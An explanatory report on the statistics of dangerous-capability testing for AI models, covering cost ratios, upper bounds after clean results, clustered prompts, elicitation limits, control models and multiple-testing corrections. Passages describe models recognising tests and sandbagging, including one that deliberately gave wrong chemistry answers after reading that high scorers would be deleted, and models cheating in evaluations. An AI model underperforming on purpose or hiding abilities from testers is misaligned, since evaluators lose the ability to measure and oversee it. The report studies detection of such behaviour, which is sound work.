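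The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a test result counts as evidence. It is the probability of getting that result from a dangerous model divided by the probability of getting it from a safe one. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the model is dangerous after the test are the odds before it, O, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The company can release the model if the odds after the test are at most 1/L, so the likelihood ratio must be at most 1/(L × O).

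Suppose the probability of danger before testing is 10%, or prior odds of 1 to 9. A dangerous model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts at some hazardous task, and a safe model never succeeds, so a single success would prove the danger. A dangerous model fails all n attempts with probability 0.9ⁿ, while a safe model always does, so the likelihood ratio for n failures is 0.9ⁿ. This ratio must be at most 9/L.

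| Cost ratio | Highest acceptable likelihood ratio | Clean attempts needed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 23 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 45 | 0.9% |

The miss rate can be as high as 90% because the odds of danger were already 1 to 9 before the test, and someone with a cost ratio of 10 would release the model at 1 to 10, so they needed little further evidence. The table also shows that strong caution can require few extra attempts. Making a miss ten times worse adds only about 22, because each clean attempt cuts the odds of danger by another tenth.

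The cost-ratio rule also avoids the oddity in the 40-task test. With the same prior and a cost ratio of 100, a tester should raise the alarm at 6 successes out of 20 tasks or 12 out of 40. Doubling the tasks reduces both kinds of error, with misses falling from 2% to 0.3% and false alarms from 20% to 9%.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) did this calculation for medicines in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* They used data on the burden of each disease to estimate the relative costs of approving a useless drug and rejecting a useful one. The usual limit on the chance of approving a useless drug is 2.5%. They calculated that it should be 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which had no existing therapy, and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

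The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has become more open to such reasoning. The agency's draft guidance lets companies base a trial's success criteria on decision theory instead of a fixed error rate, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) adds that designs without a fixed error rate need the agency's agreement and an analysis of how they would perform in many scenarios. AI companies have no equivalent of the disease data, so their cost ratios will be much rougher.

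### When a dispute about facts looks like one about values

The prior odds and the cost ratio affect the rule only through their product. Doubling one has the same effect as doubling the other. Here are the clean attempts needed for different combinations, with the same hazardous task as before:

| Chance of danger before testing | Cost ratio 10 | Cost ratio 100 | Cost ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
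| 1% | 0 | 1 | 22 |
| 10% | 1 | 23 | 45 |
| 50% | 22 | 44 | 66 |

Suppose two reviewers agree that a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm. One thinks the model has a 1% chance of being dangerous and is satisfied after 1 clean attempt. The other thinks the chance is 50% and requires 44 clean attempts. The first will probably call the second overcautious, and the second will call the first reckless. But they have the same values, so they would do better to discuss what the previous model could do and how much this one has improved.

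Conversely, three reviewers with cost ratios of 10, 100 and 1,000 could all ask for about 22 attempts because their priors differ. They would agree on this model but disagree sharply once new evidence gave them the same prior.

Other factual assumptions matter as much. If a dangerous model succeeds in only 1% of attempts, someone with a 10% prior and a cost ratio of 100 needs 240 clean attempts instead of 23. If instead safe models succeed in 5% of attempts, a clean result is weaker evidence of safety, and the number rises from 23 to 45. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes common capability thresholds for the industry, bases its misuse thresholds on expected harm. It reports that experts' estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, a key input, are still missing for biological risks. Two companies with the same cost ratio could therefore set very different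 standards.

The same calculation shows the relative costs that a conventional limit implies. In the example, a tester who always stops at a 5% miss rate behaves as if a miss were 180 times worse than a false alarm, given a 10% prior. The implied ratio is only 20 with a 50% prior, and 1,980 with a 1% prior. To work out how much a company fears a miss, readers therefore need to know both the miss rate it tolerates and how likely it thought the danger was before testing.

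People can also count the same worry twice. Someone frightened of a pandemic may reasonably choose a high cost ratio, but then also raise the prior "to be safe", even though the severity of a pandemic doesn't make this model more likely to cause one. Asking each reviewer for the two numbers separately, before the test, would make the double counting easier to notice.

When people can't agree on a prior, the tester can use a minimax rule, which sets the cutoff so that the larger of the two expected losses, one if the model is dangerous and one if it is safe, is as small as possible. In the 20-task test with a cost ratio of 10, the best whole-number cutoff is 6 successes, and the expected loss in either case is about a fifth of the cost of a false alarm. The statistician Bruno de Finetti thought such rules "quite untenable". Neyman replied that he and Pearson had meant minimax for particular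 situations and never as a general principle. Limiting the rule this way seems right, since it ignores evidence about the prior and would use the same cutoff for a tiny model as for the most capable one ever built.

### What a false alarm costs

Kaur treats a false alarm as an unnecessary delay. The harm from that delay depends on who was waiting for the model. For vaccine researchers, it depends on how many of them lose access, for how long, and whether another tool would serve them nearly as well. Blocking a graduate student for a week while she gets approval does far less harm than closing off a field for a year.

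The harm from delayed defence is harder to estimate. Defenders of computer systems need many of the same skills as attackers, so restricting a model can leave flaws unfixed. But a false alarm by definition restricts a model below the capability threshold, so the only loss is the help this weaker model could have given defenders. The defensive benefits of a dangerous model belong in the numerator of the ratio L, because they reduce the net harm of releasing it. More exactly, L is the extra harm from releasing a dangerous model rather than restricting it, divided by the extra harm from restricting a harmless model rather than releasing it.

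Restricting a model can also help defenders if they get it first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyses model release as a game. In that game, public release leads to a race in which neither side gains much protection, while a temporary gap in capability makes people better off. How long the developer should commit to maintaining the gap depends on the cost of delay and the cost of each defensive action. Nobody can observe these costs directly, so the paper uses a range of values. A company estimating the cost of a false alarm should probably also use a range instead of a single figure.

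Expense is easier to measure, but companies can still overstate it. If a company would need the same security for its next model in six months, the false alarm only made it pay six months early. Lost sales are a cost to the company, but the public loses much less if customers switch to a similar product. A company that counts all its lost sales, but only its own share of the damage from a catastrophe, will get a lower cost ratio than the public would.

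Repeated false alarms may also damage a company's credibility, and governments and customers may then ignore its next warning. This worry is reasonable but easy to exaggerate, since outsiders can rarely be sure that an alarm was false. A company that missed a real danger would also lose credibility, and probably more.

These costs depend on the response, so the cost ratio for a single model does too. Suppose a miss costs 1,000 units, and the only available precaution is a filter that costs 1 unit if the model is harmless. The cost ratio is 1,000, and with a 10% prior the company needs 45 clean attempts before skipping the filter. If the only available precaution is instead a six-month hold that costs 100 units, the ratio is 10, and 1 clean attempt is enough to skip the hold. So when a company says that a test was good enough, it should say which precaution it skipped on the basis of that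 test.

### When a miss has unlimited cost

Some people think that no benefit could justify any chance of human extinction. In the cost-ratio rule, this means that L has no upper limit. As L grows, 1/L shrinks towards zero, so the likelihood ratio has to be zero as well. But 0.9ⁿ stays above zero however many clean attempts there are, so no finite test of this kind permits release unless the chance of danger was exactly zero to begin with. A Neyman-Pearson tester who allows no misses can't permit release after such a test either.

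Taken literally, this rule forbids far more than its supporters intend. The chance that a very weak chatbot contributes to a catastrophe is tiny but not exactly zero, so nobody could release it either. A risk of one in a billion would be as unacceptable as a risk of one in two. Holding a model back may also carry some chance of catastrophe if, for example, the model would have helped stop a pandemic. Both options then have unlimited expected harm, and the rule gives no way to rank them. One can still choose the option with the lower probability of catastrophe, but that requires weighing evidence, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

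A very large but finite cost ratio gives people most of what they want from an unlimited one. In the worked example, a ratio of a million requires 111 clean attempts. Anyone who thinks a million understates the disaster can raise the ratio to a billion, which requires 176 clean attempts, or 65 more.

This works only if the test is sound. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the test could never reveal the danger, perhaps because the elicitation was poor or the model recognised the test and hid its ability. Then a dangerous model has at least a 1% chance of a clean result after any number of attempts, and the likelihood ratio cannot fall below 0.01. With a 10% prior, no amount of this testing can justify release once the cost ratio exceeds 900, a level many people would consider moderate.

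Kaur makes a related point about models that change their behaviour when they detect a test. If one such strategy shapes all the results, it limits how much combining more tests can reveal. Where no feasible benchmark could provide enough evidence, Kaur recommends that the field rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. For a cost ratio of 1,000 in the example, this could mean finding independent reasons to think the model is weak, which would lower the prior, or checking whether the elicitation works on a model known to be dangerous.

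Another proposal is to set a maximum probability of catastrophe, such as one in a million, without assigning catastrophe a cost. This rule may be easier to explain to the public. But releasing a model whenever the chance that it is dangerous is at most one in a million is equivalent to using a cost ratio of about a million. The company has still made a trade-off and needs a reason for choosing one in a million over one in a thousand.

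Companies can also reduce the harm a miss would cause. If safeguards would prevent 99% of the harm from a dangerous model, they lower a cost ratio from 100,000 to 1,000, and the number of clean attempts needed in the worked example falls from 89 to 45. If the harm were treated as unlimited, the same safeguards would change nothing, because 1% of an unlimited loss is still unlimited. A rule that assumes unlimited harm is therefore a poor guide to protecting people from catastrophe.

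## What a clean test result can rule out

The last worked example assumed that a dangerous model succeeds at a hazardous task once in every ten attempts. In practice, testers don't know the rate. They often have a clean result, meaning that the model never succeeded, and want to know which success rates they can rule out. If the attempts were independent, they can calculate this with one line of algebra. It is much harder to establish that the attempts were independent and that the test could have revealed the ability.

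### From zero successes to an upper bound

If a model succeeds at each attempt with probability p, it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose testers consider a 1% success rate dangerous and pass every model with a clean result. With 100 attempts, they would miss a model with exactly that rate 37% of the time. With 299 attempts, the miss rate falls just below 5%. To get the same miss rate for a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time, they would need 2,995 attempts.

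Testers can also turn the calculation round and ask how high the success rate could be. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate that would produce a clean result exactly 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

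| Clean attempts | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The probability that the true rate lies below the 95% bound depends partly on how likely each rate was before the test, so it need not be 95%. The bound also isn't an estimate of the rate, since a model that could never do the task would get the same bound as one that could but failed every trial by chance.

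Whether a bound is low enough depends partly on how many tries an attacker gets. After 520 clean attempts, the success rate could still be 0.57%. At that rate, someone with 100 tries has a 44% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone with 1,000 tries is almost certain to. A hacker can often automate thousands of attempts and see at once which one worked. A novice following laboratory instructions may have the materials for only one or two attempts, so the same clean result is much more reassuring about the novice.

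Developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, but models in use answer billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating the risk at a larger scale from a small test, even one with a clean result. The researchers measured each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, which can be above zero even when the answer they saw was harmless. They then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method assumes that later users will send the same kinds of queries, and its forecasts can vary with the particular queries in the test.

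### How many successes to allow

The company still has to choose which success rate to rule out. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) builds this choice into a one-sided test. Testers set a limit on the success rate, run n independent trials, and conclude that the capability is absent at that rate only if the number of successes is low enough. This applies the presumption of danger described earlier to a single rate.

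"Low enough" doesn't have to mean zero. Suppose the company considers a 1% success rate dangerous and 0.1% harmless. Each of the following rules limits misses to 5%:

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | False alarms for a model with a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% |
| 2 | 628 | 3% |

Requiring a perfectly clean result rules out a 1% rate with the fewest attempts, but it flags a quarter of the models that the company itself regards as harmless. Another 329 attempts would avoid most of those false alarms. Whether they are worth running depends on how serious each false alarm would be.

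Testers have to choose a row before they start. A tester might otherwise stop at 299 attempts if there have been no successes, continue to 473 if there have been any and accept one, and if that fails too, continue to 628 and accept two. This gives a dangerous model three chances to pass, so the miss rate is about 9%, although each rule on its own would have kept it to 5%.

The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that lets people check the results after every attempt without this problem. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) describes its use in verifying computer systems. With the same two rates, and a target of 5% for each error, it works like this:

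1. Start with a likelihood ratio of 1.
2. After a success, multiply the ratio by 10, because a success is ten times as likely at a 1% rate as at 0.1%. After a failure, multiply it by 0.991, which is 99% divided by 99.9%.
3. Raise the alarm if the ratio reaches 19, which is 0.95 divided by 0.05. Clear the model if it falls to 1/19. Otherwise, run another attempt.

A model that never succeeds passes after 326 attempts. A model that succeeds once needs 580 failures to pass, and two successes in the first 185 attempts trigger the alarm. A harmless model takes a little over 400 attempts on average, about a third fewer than the 628 in the table. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a related tool called optstop, which stops an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable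 enough. Getting a precise estimate is a different goal from limiting the miss rate, so a company using such a tool would still need to work out its error rates.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published data. They found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability had too little statistical power to detect the success rates that the accompanying policy claims implied. Even fifty attempts can be too few, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail all fifty about 60% of the time.

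### Common harms and rare ones

Kaur made a similar comparison for eight public test suites, most of them lists of prompts meant to provoke a harmful answer. The best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, and the largest has 2,100. The middle columns of the table below give the probability that a model with each true rate of harmful answers would produce none.

| True rate of harmful answers | Clean result on 520 prompts | Clean result on 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to limit this to 5% |
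|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 12% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 81% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 98% | 299,572 |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to rule out a 1% rate, but none can rule out a 0.1% rate. For the rarest harms in the table, the suites would need to be at least 100 times larger. Kaur concludes that the suites are adequate for common harms and that a company with a clean result on a rare harm should report only the upper bound.

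The suites do worse at comparing two models, which a company has to do to show that a new model is safer than the last. They have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting a fall in harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, describes the mathematics as elementary, so anyone can check it. The calculation assumes the harm rates and uses only the size of each test suite. The XSTest suite uses safe prompts to test whether models refuse too often, and another suite is a multiple-choice quiz, so neither could show that harmful answers are rare, even if it were large enough. A company also can't learn from the audit which row of the table applies to it. Kaur claims only that current evidence doesn't rule out a rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for help with weapons, not that the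 rate is actually that low.

Kaur's calculations also show that a clean result is sometimes stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. If testers want to know whether the rate of harmful answers is 1% or 0.5%, they should expect about five from 520 prompts at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. Seeing only one therefore favours the lower rate, and seeing none favours it more. But if they want to know whether the model can produce a working answer at all, one reproducible success proves that it can, while even hundreds of failures are weak evidence that it can't. Definitions of capability thresholds, such as "significantly help" a novice, are compatible with both questions, so testers need to say which one they are answering.

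### Attempts that are not independent

All of these calculations assume that each attempt is independent of the others. But test writers often produce ten variants of one question, or ask several questions about one passage. A model that fails one question in such a group will probably fail the others, so the extra failures add little evidence.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged language-model researchers to adopt a correction that social scientists already used. On one reading-comprehension test, the margin of error was three times as large once Miller allowed for questions that shared a passage. The size of the problem depends on the *design effect*:

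design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, which is roughly the number of independent questions that would give the same information.

Suppose the 520 prompts come in families of 10, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. The design effect is 1.9, the effective sample size is 274, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into these formulas is only a rough approximation. A beta-binomial model, which represents the clusters directly, gives about 0.8%. If the 520 prompts came from 10 templates and the model always performed the same on every version of a template, testers would have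 only 10 independent observations and an upper bound of 26%.

Correlations between questions vary widely from test to test. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, derives about 45 questions from each rule. Correlations between questions from the same rule were near 0.9, so the design effect was about 40 and the test was equivalent to only about 130 independent questions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, examined school maths problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of scores across draws was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Clustering mattered less for coding tasks, where 40 tasks from two software projects were equivalent to about 26 chosen at random.

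If a test result is clean because every attempt failed, the results don't vary, so testers can't use them to estimate the correlation. Qiu's approach is to estimate it from earlier results on similar questions. For the coding tasks, results from 10 earlier systems predicted the effect of clustering on a typical new system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. On the maths problems, intervals widened in this way worked well for single attempts, but not when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. With that scoring, they contained the true score only 76–85% of the time in the most clustered tests. Dangerous capability tests often allow several attempts, as the virology tasks for Claude Opus 4 did, so their error bars may need more than the standard correction.

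Repeating the same prompt has a similar limit. Miller explains that more samples remove the noise in a model's answers to a given question, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Suppose a model fails 10 attempts at each of 30 tasks. The 300 failures rule out an average success rate above 1% on those 30 tasks. But the testers have seen only 30 tasks, so the model could still reliably complete up to 9.5% of similar tasks.

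Readers sometimes can't tell which kind of rate a report describes. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic took five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt, but not the rate per answer, which matters more to someone using the model. Kaur also points out that an expert who sends a model 100 messages, adjusting each one to the previous reply, has run only one trial. To run a second, someone has to start again without knowing what worked the first time.

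Small tests also need the right formula. The textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n). With no successes, the square root is zero, so a model that fails all 20 tasks in a test scores 0% ± 0%, although its true success rate could be nearly 14%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and found that these intervals contain the true success rate less often than they should, even with 100 questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, another formula designed for proportions. When questions came in clusters, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave reliable intervals at every sample size. Many dangerous capability tests have no more than 100 questions, including the set of 33 bioweapons questions that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.

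### Weak elicitation

Testers can fix all of this with more tasks and better formulas, but not the earlier problem of a test that could never reveal the danger. If h is the probability that the procedure is blind in this way to a dangerous model, the miss rate becomes:

h + (1 − h)(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose there is a 20% chance (h) that the procedure doesn't work, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of success when it does. With 299 attempts, the miss rate is 24%, compared with 5% if the procedure always worked. Making ten times as many attempts would lower the miss rate only to 20%, while halving h would lower it to about 15% with no extra attempts.

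Weak elicitation is the most familiar reason a test misses a capability. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers later gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the evaluation group METR had also found by 2024 that, on some tasks, the choice of elicitation made a much larger difference than the model version.

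With recent models, the token limit for each attempt matters a great deal. AISI raised the limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million and found that performance on software tasks rose by about 25%. On one of those tests, performance was still rising beyond ten times the limit that public evaluations typically report. AISI also found that the computation needed for a task grows in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A low limit will therefore tend to cause failures on the longest tasks first, and these may well include the most dangerous ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes limits of 50 million tokens per attempt for hacking challenges and 100 million for a longer cyber task with 32 milestones. The RNA exercise that reviewers questioned for Claude Mythos 5.1 had a limit of 1 million tokens.

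A model that runs out of tokens might have failed the task even with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached the token limit in about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, but it may have been spending tokens without making progress. Another usually gave up long before the limit. Companies could make their clean results easier to judge by publishing success rates at several token budgets. If the rate is still zero after a tenfold increase in the budget, the limit is a less likely explanation for the failures.

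Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish the least a model can do but never the most, because someone may always find a better way to use it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how badly particular models will score on some measure of risk. These positions are close, because Redwood's bound concerns particular models in a particular setting, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse by people, testers only need to be better than attackers at bringing out the ability. Testers have some advantages, such as access to versions without safeguards and the chance to train the model further. They would lose much of their lead if someone stole the model, and their lead is smaller over a government than over an amateur. Testers who report a clean result should therefore state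 whose efforts they think they have exceeded.

### Tasks unlike the threat

Even perfect elicitation shows only how well a model does on the tasks in the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) explain in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a model's score is a fair guide to other questions from the same population if the test questions are a large enough independent sample of that population and the model hasn't trained on them. Any wider conclusion needs extra assumptions, which researchers should state and support with evidence.

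One of their case studies shows how easily people can overinterpret failure. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers competed to predict events in young people's lives, and every model did badly. Such events may be fundamentally unpredictable, as some researchers wondered, but the sample may also have been too small, or the data may have lacked the information needed to predict them. Someone who infers from failed proxy tasks that a model can't help with a weapon has to rule out similar explanations.

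Kaur states mathematically that the harm rate in use can be close to 100% while the rate in the test is close to zero, if harmful answers are concentrated in situations the test almost never samples. To see how far benchmarks depart from ordinary use, Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of attack prompts with about 9,000 messages from real chatbot users. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' messages. Most of those users were not attackers, though, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

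Tests can also stop short of the most dangerous abilities. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models a case in which the chance of detecting an ability drops to 10% above a certain level of danger, perhaps because testers lacked the resources to design harder tests. Past that level, the testers' estimate of what the AI can do falls further and further below the truth.

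### Models that recognise tests

A model may also do worse because it is being tested. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that some models can tell tests from real use and behave differently as a result, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, describes an experiment in which a model worked out the right answers to a chemistry test but submitted wrong ones after reading that high-scoring models would be deleted.

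Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart discuss training a model on correct answers to bring out abilities that sandbagging hides. They expect this to work for skills that people can already demonstrate, but to fail for abilities beyond human ones, because nobody has correct answers to train on.

### Measuring the miss rate with known cases

Testers can partly measure how often a test misses a capability by using a *positive control*, a model they already know has it. They run the whole procedure on this model, with the same prompts, tools, budget and graders, and see whether they detect the capability. The share of positive controls in which they don't detect it is an estimate of the miss rate. Harmless models serve as negative controls, and the share wrongly flagged is an estimate of the false alarm rate. In its work on models that cheat in evaluations,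 AISI similarly checked its automatic monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. It treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor might still miss some cases.

Controls can be much more valuable than extra prompts. Suppose they show that a procedure catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. One clean run then cuts the odds that a model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were, because dangerous models pass 10% of the time and safe ones 90%. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to match this when distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. If the same procedure wrongly flagged 85% of safe models, a clean run would reduce the odds of danger by only a third. Kaur therefore wants companies to report both rates. Many laboratories build suitable control models, but almost none publish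 how often their procedures catch them.

The upper bounds from the start of this section apply to controls too:

| Capable models the procedure caught | 95% upper bound on its miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 45% |
| 10 of 10 | 26% |
| 9 of 10 | 39% |
| 59 of 59 | 5% |

Nobody has 59 independent models known to be capable of helping with a pandemic weapon, and building them would be dangerous. Testers could instead use harmless skills of similar difficulty or run several versions of one model, but those versions would be a cluster as described above. So for the most serious capabilities, a company that promises a 5% miss rate for its whole procedure is basing much of that figure on judgment.

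*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) shows that a miss rate can depend heavily on the kind of control. It tests a method for spotting deliberate underperformance from unusual patterns of answers. At a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of 171 genuine models, the method caught between 18% and 100% of runs known to be underperforming, depending on the type of underperformance. Each type had only 10 or 11 runs. An average across the types would mean little to someone who didn't know which type to expect.

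Controls may also be easier to catch than the models that testers worry about. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that further training brought out hidden abilities in every model deliberately built to hide them, but it warns that real cases may be harder. Kaur notes that if the model under test behaves differently when it detects a test and the control does not, the measured miss rate will be too low.

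These doubts matter more the closer the model came to succeeding. AISI considers an argument from inability good evidence of safety for weak enough systems if developers explain why their tests were sufficient, but says confidence in it should fall as results approach the threshold. Suppose two models both fail a ten-step task 50 times, but one never gets past the first step while the other regularly completes nine. The upper bound on the success rate is 6% for both, but a slightly better prompt or a larger budget could easily make the second model succeed.

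## Running many tests at once

The calculations so far concern one test of one capability. A company usually tests a model for several capabilities, often with several tests for each, and then repeats the work for the next model. Every extra test is another chance for error. Statisticians have standard corrections for this, but most of them limit false positives, so whether they make a safety test better or worse depends on which claim has the burden of proof.

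### Presuming that each capability is absent

Suppose a tester runs ten independent tests, presumes each time that the model lacks the capability, and limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% per test. A model that lacks all ten capabilities triggers no false alarms with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one is about 40%. Statisticians call this chance the *family-wise error rate*. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which compares eleven ways of handling multiple comparisons, defines it as the probability of any false positive across all the comparisons.

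The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests and an overall level of 5%, each test gets a level of 0.5%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, even if the tests are related.

The correction also increases misses. Suppose a one-sided test has 80% power at the 5% level and its results follow a normal distribution. The alarm goes off at 1.64 standard errors above the harmless average, and a dangerous model scores 2.49 standard errors above it on average. Correcting for ten tests raises the alarm threshold to 2.58, so the test misses more than half of dangerous models.

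| Number of tests | Level for each | Miss rate for each | Extra observations needed to restore 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | None |
| 5 | 1% | 44% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 54% | 89% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 73% | 150% |

The damage is worst when a model has only one of the ten dangerous capabilities. If it had three, independent tests would miss all three only about 15% of the time.

Scientists use these corrections to avoid reporting chance results as discoveries. In a dangerous capability test, the discovery would be a dangerous capability, so the corrections make that capability harder to detect. A similar effect occurs with the tests in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026), which check whether a model's stated uncertainty is accurate. The null hypothesis is that it is accurate, and the model is rejected if a *p-value* is too low. A p-value is the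 probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. With ten checks, the Bonferroni rule lowers the threshold for each p-value from 5% to 0.5%, which makes an inaccurate model more likely to be accepted.

Drug regulators treat tests for benefits and tests for harms differently. In *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), the European regulator EMEA wanted companies to control false positives when claiming that a drug works, because a company could otherwise pick the most favourable of several results. But it called correcting for multiple tests "counterproductive" when the tests serve to flag possible harms. Benda (2017) repeated this advice in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*. The FDA's guidance on trial statistics accepts corrections for safety data but notes that the type II error, here a missed harm, "is usually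 of more concern". It also advises care in interpreting uncorrected findings, since some flags will be false.

The European regulators made an exception for companies that want to make a formal claim about a drug's safety. Such a claim has to meet the same standard as a claim that the drug works. An AI company that announces that its model lacks a dangerous capability is making a similar claim.

### Presuming that each capability is present

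Now suppose the company presumes danger and wants to show that the model has none of the ten capabilities. It limits misses to 5% on each test and clears the model only if every test clears it. If the model can help with a virus, the company will wrongly clear it only if the virus test misses that capability, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other nine tests can only make a wrong clearance less likely. The overall miss rate stays at or below 5% without a correction for multiple tests, regardless of how the tests are related.

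Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*. *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014) discusses its use for generic drugs, which must deliver about as much of the drug as the original. A generic has to pass one test showing that it doesn't deliver much more and another showing that it doesn't deliver much less. Berger points out that if each test has a 5% error limit, the pair does too, whereas most other ways of combining tests require a stricter limit for each.

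Requiring a model to pass every test increases false alarms. If each test clears a harmless model 80% of the time, ten independent tests all clear it only 11% of the time. For all ten to clear 90% of harmless models, each test would have to clear about 99% of them, which takes roughly two and a half times as many observations. EMEA similarly warned drug companies that when a drug must succeed on every measure, the chances of wrongly failing it can add up, and that they should plan for larger trials.

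### Clearing each capability separately

The intersection-union rule protects people only if the company waits for all ten clearances before it acts. Suppose the company removes the cybersecurity safeguards as soon as the cybersecurity test clears, regardless of the biology results. If a model has all ten capabilities and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that the company removes at least one set of safeguards it needed. To keep that chance below 5%, the company has to correct the threshold for each test. The Bonferroni correction makes the company more cautious here because it limits the chance of missing a dangerous capability.

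The public is exposed to all ten decisions, even though a company could fairly say that each has its own 5% limit and that it never promised anything about the whole set. If the harms add up, it may be better to set the limit for each capability from its own cost ratio. A correction for multiple tests is more useful when a single wrong clearance would be enough for a catastrophe.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start from the null hypothesis that a capability is present at some chosen rate, and they derive two corrections for testing several capabilities at once. Under one of them, the Bonferroni correction, a company that tests ten capabilities and considers a 1% success rate dangerous would need 528 attempts without a success to clear each of the ten, instead of 299.

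The other is the *Simes* correction, which in its standard form works like this:

1. Put the m p-values in order from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 5%/m, the second with twice that, and so on, until the largest is compared with 5%.
3. If any p-value is within its limit, reject the hypothesis that every null is true.

Suppose a company tests for three capabilities, with the null hypothesis that each is present, and gets p-values of 2%, 3% and 4%. At an overall threshold of 5%, the Bonferroni correction requires each p-value to be below about 1.7%, so the company can't rule out any of them. The Simes test rejects the hypothesis that all three are present, because the largest p-value, 4%, is below 5%. But this shows only that at least one is absent, without identifying which, so it doesn't help the company much in deciding which safeguards to keep.

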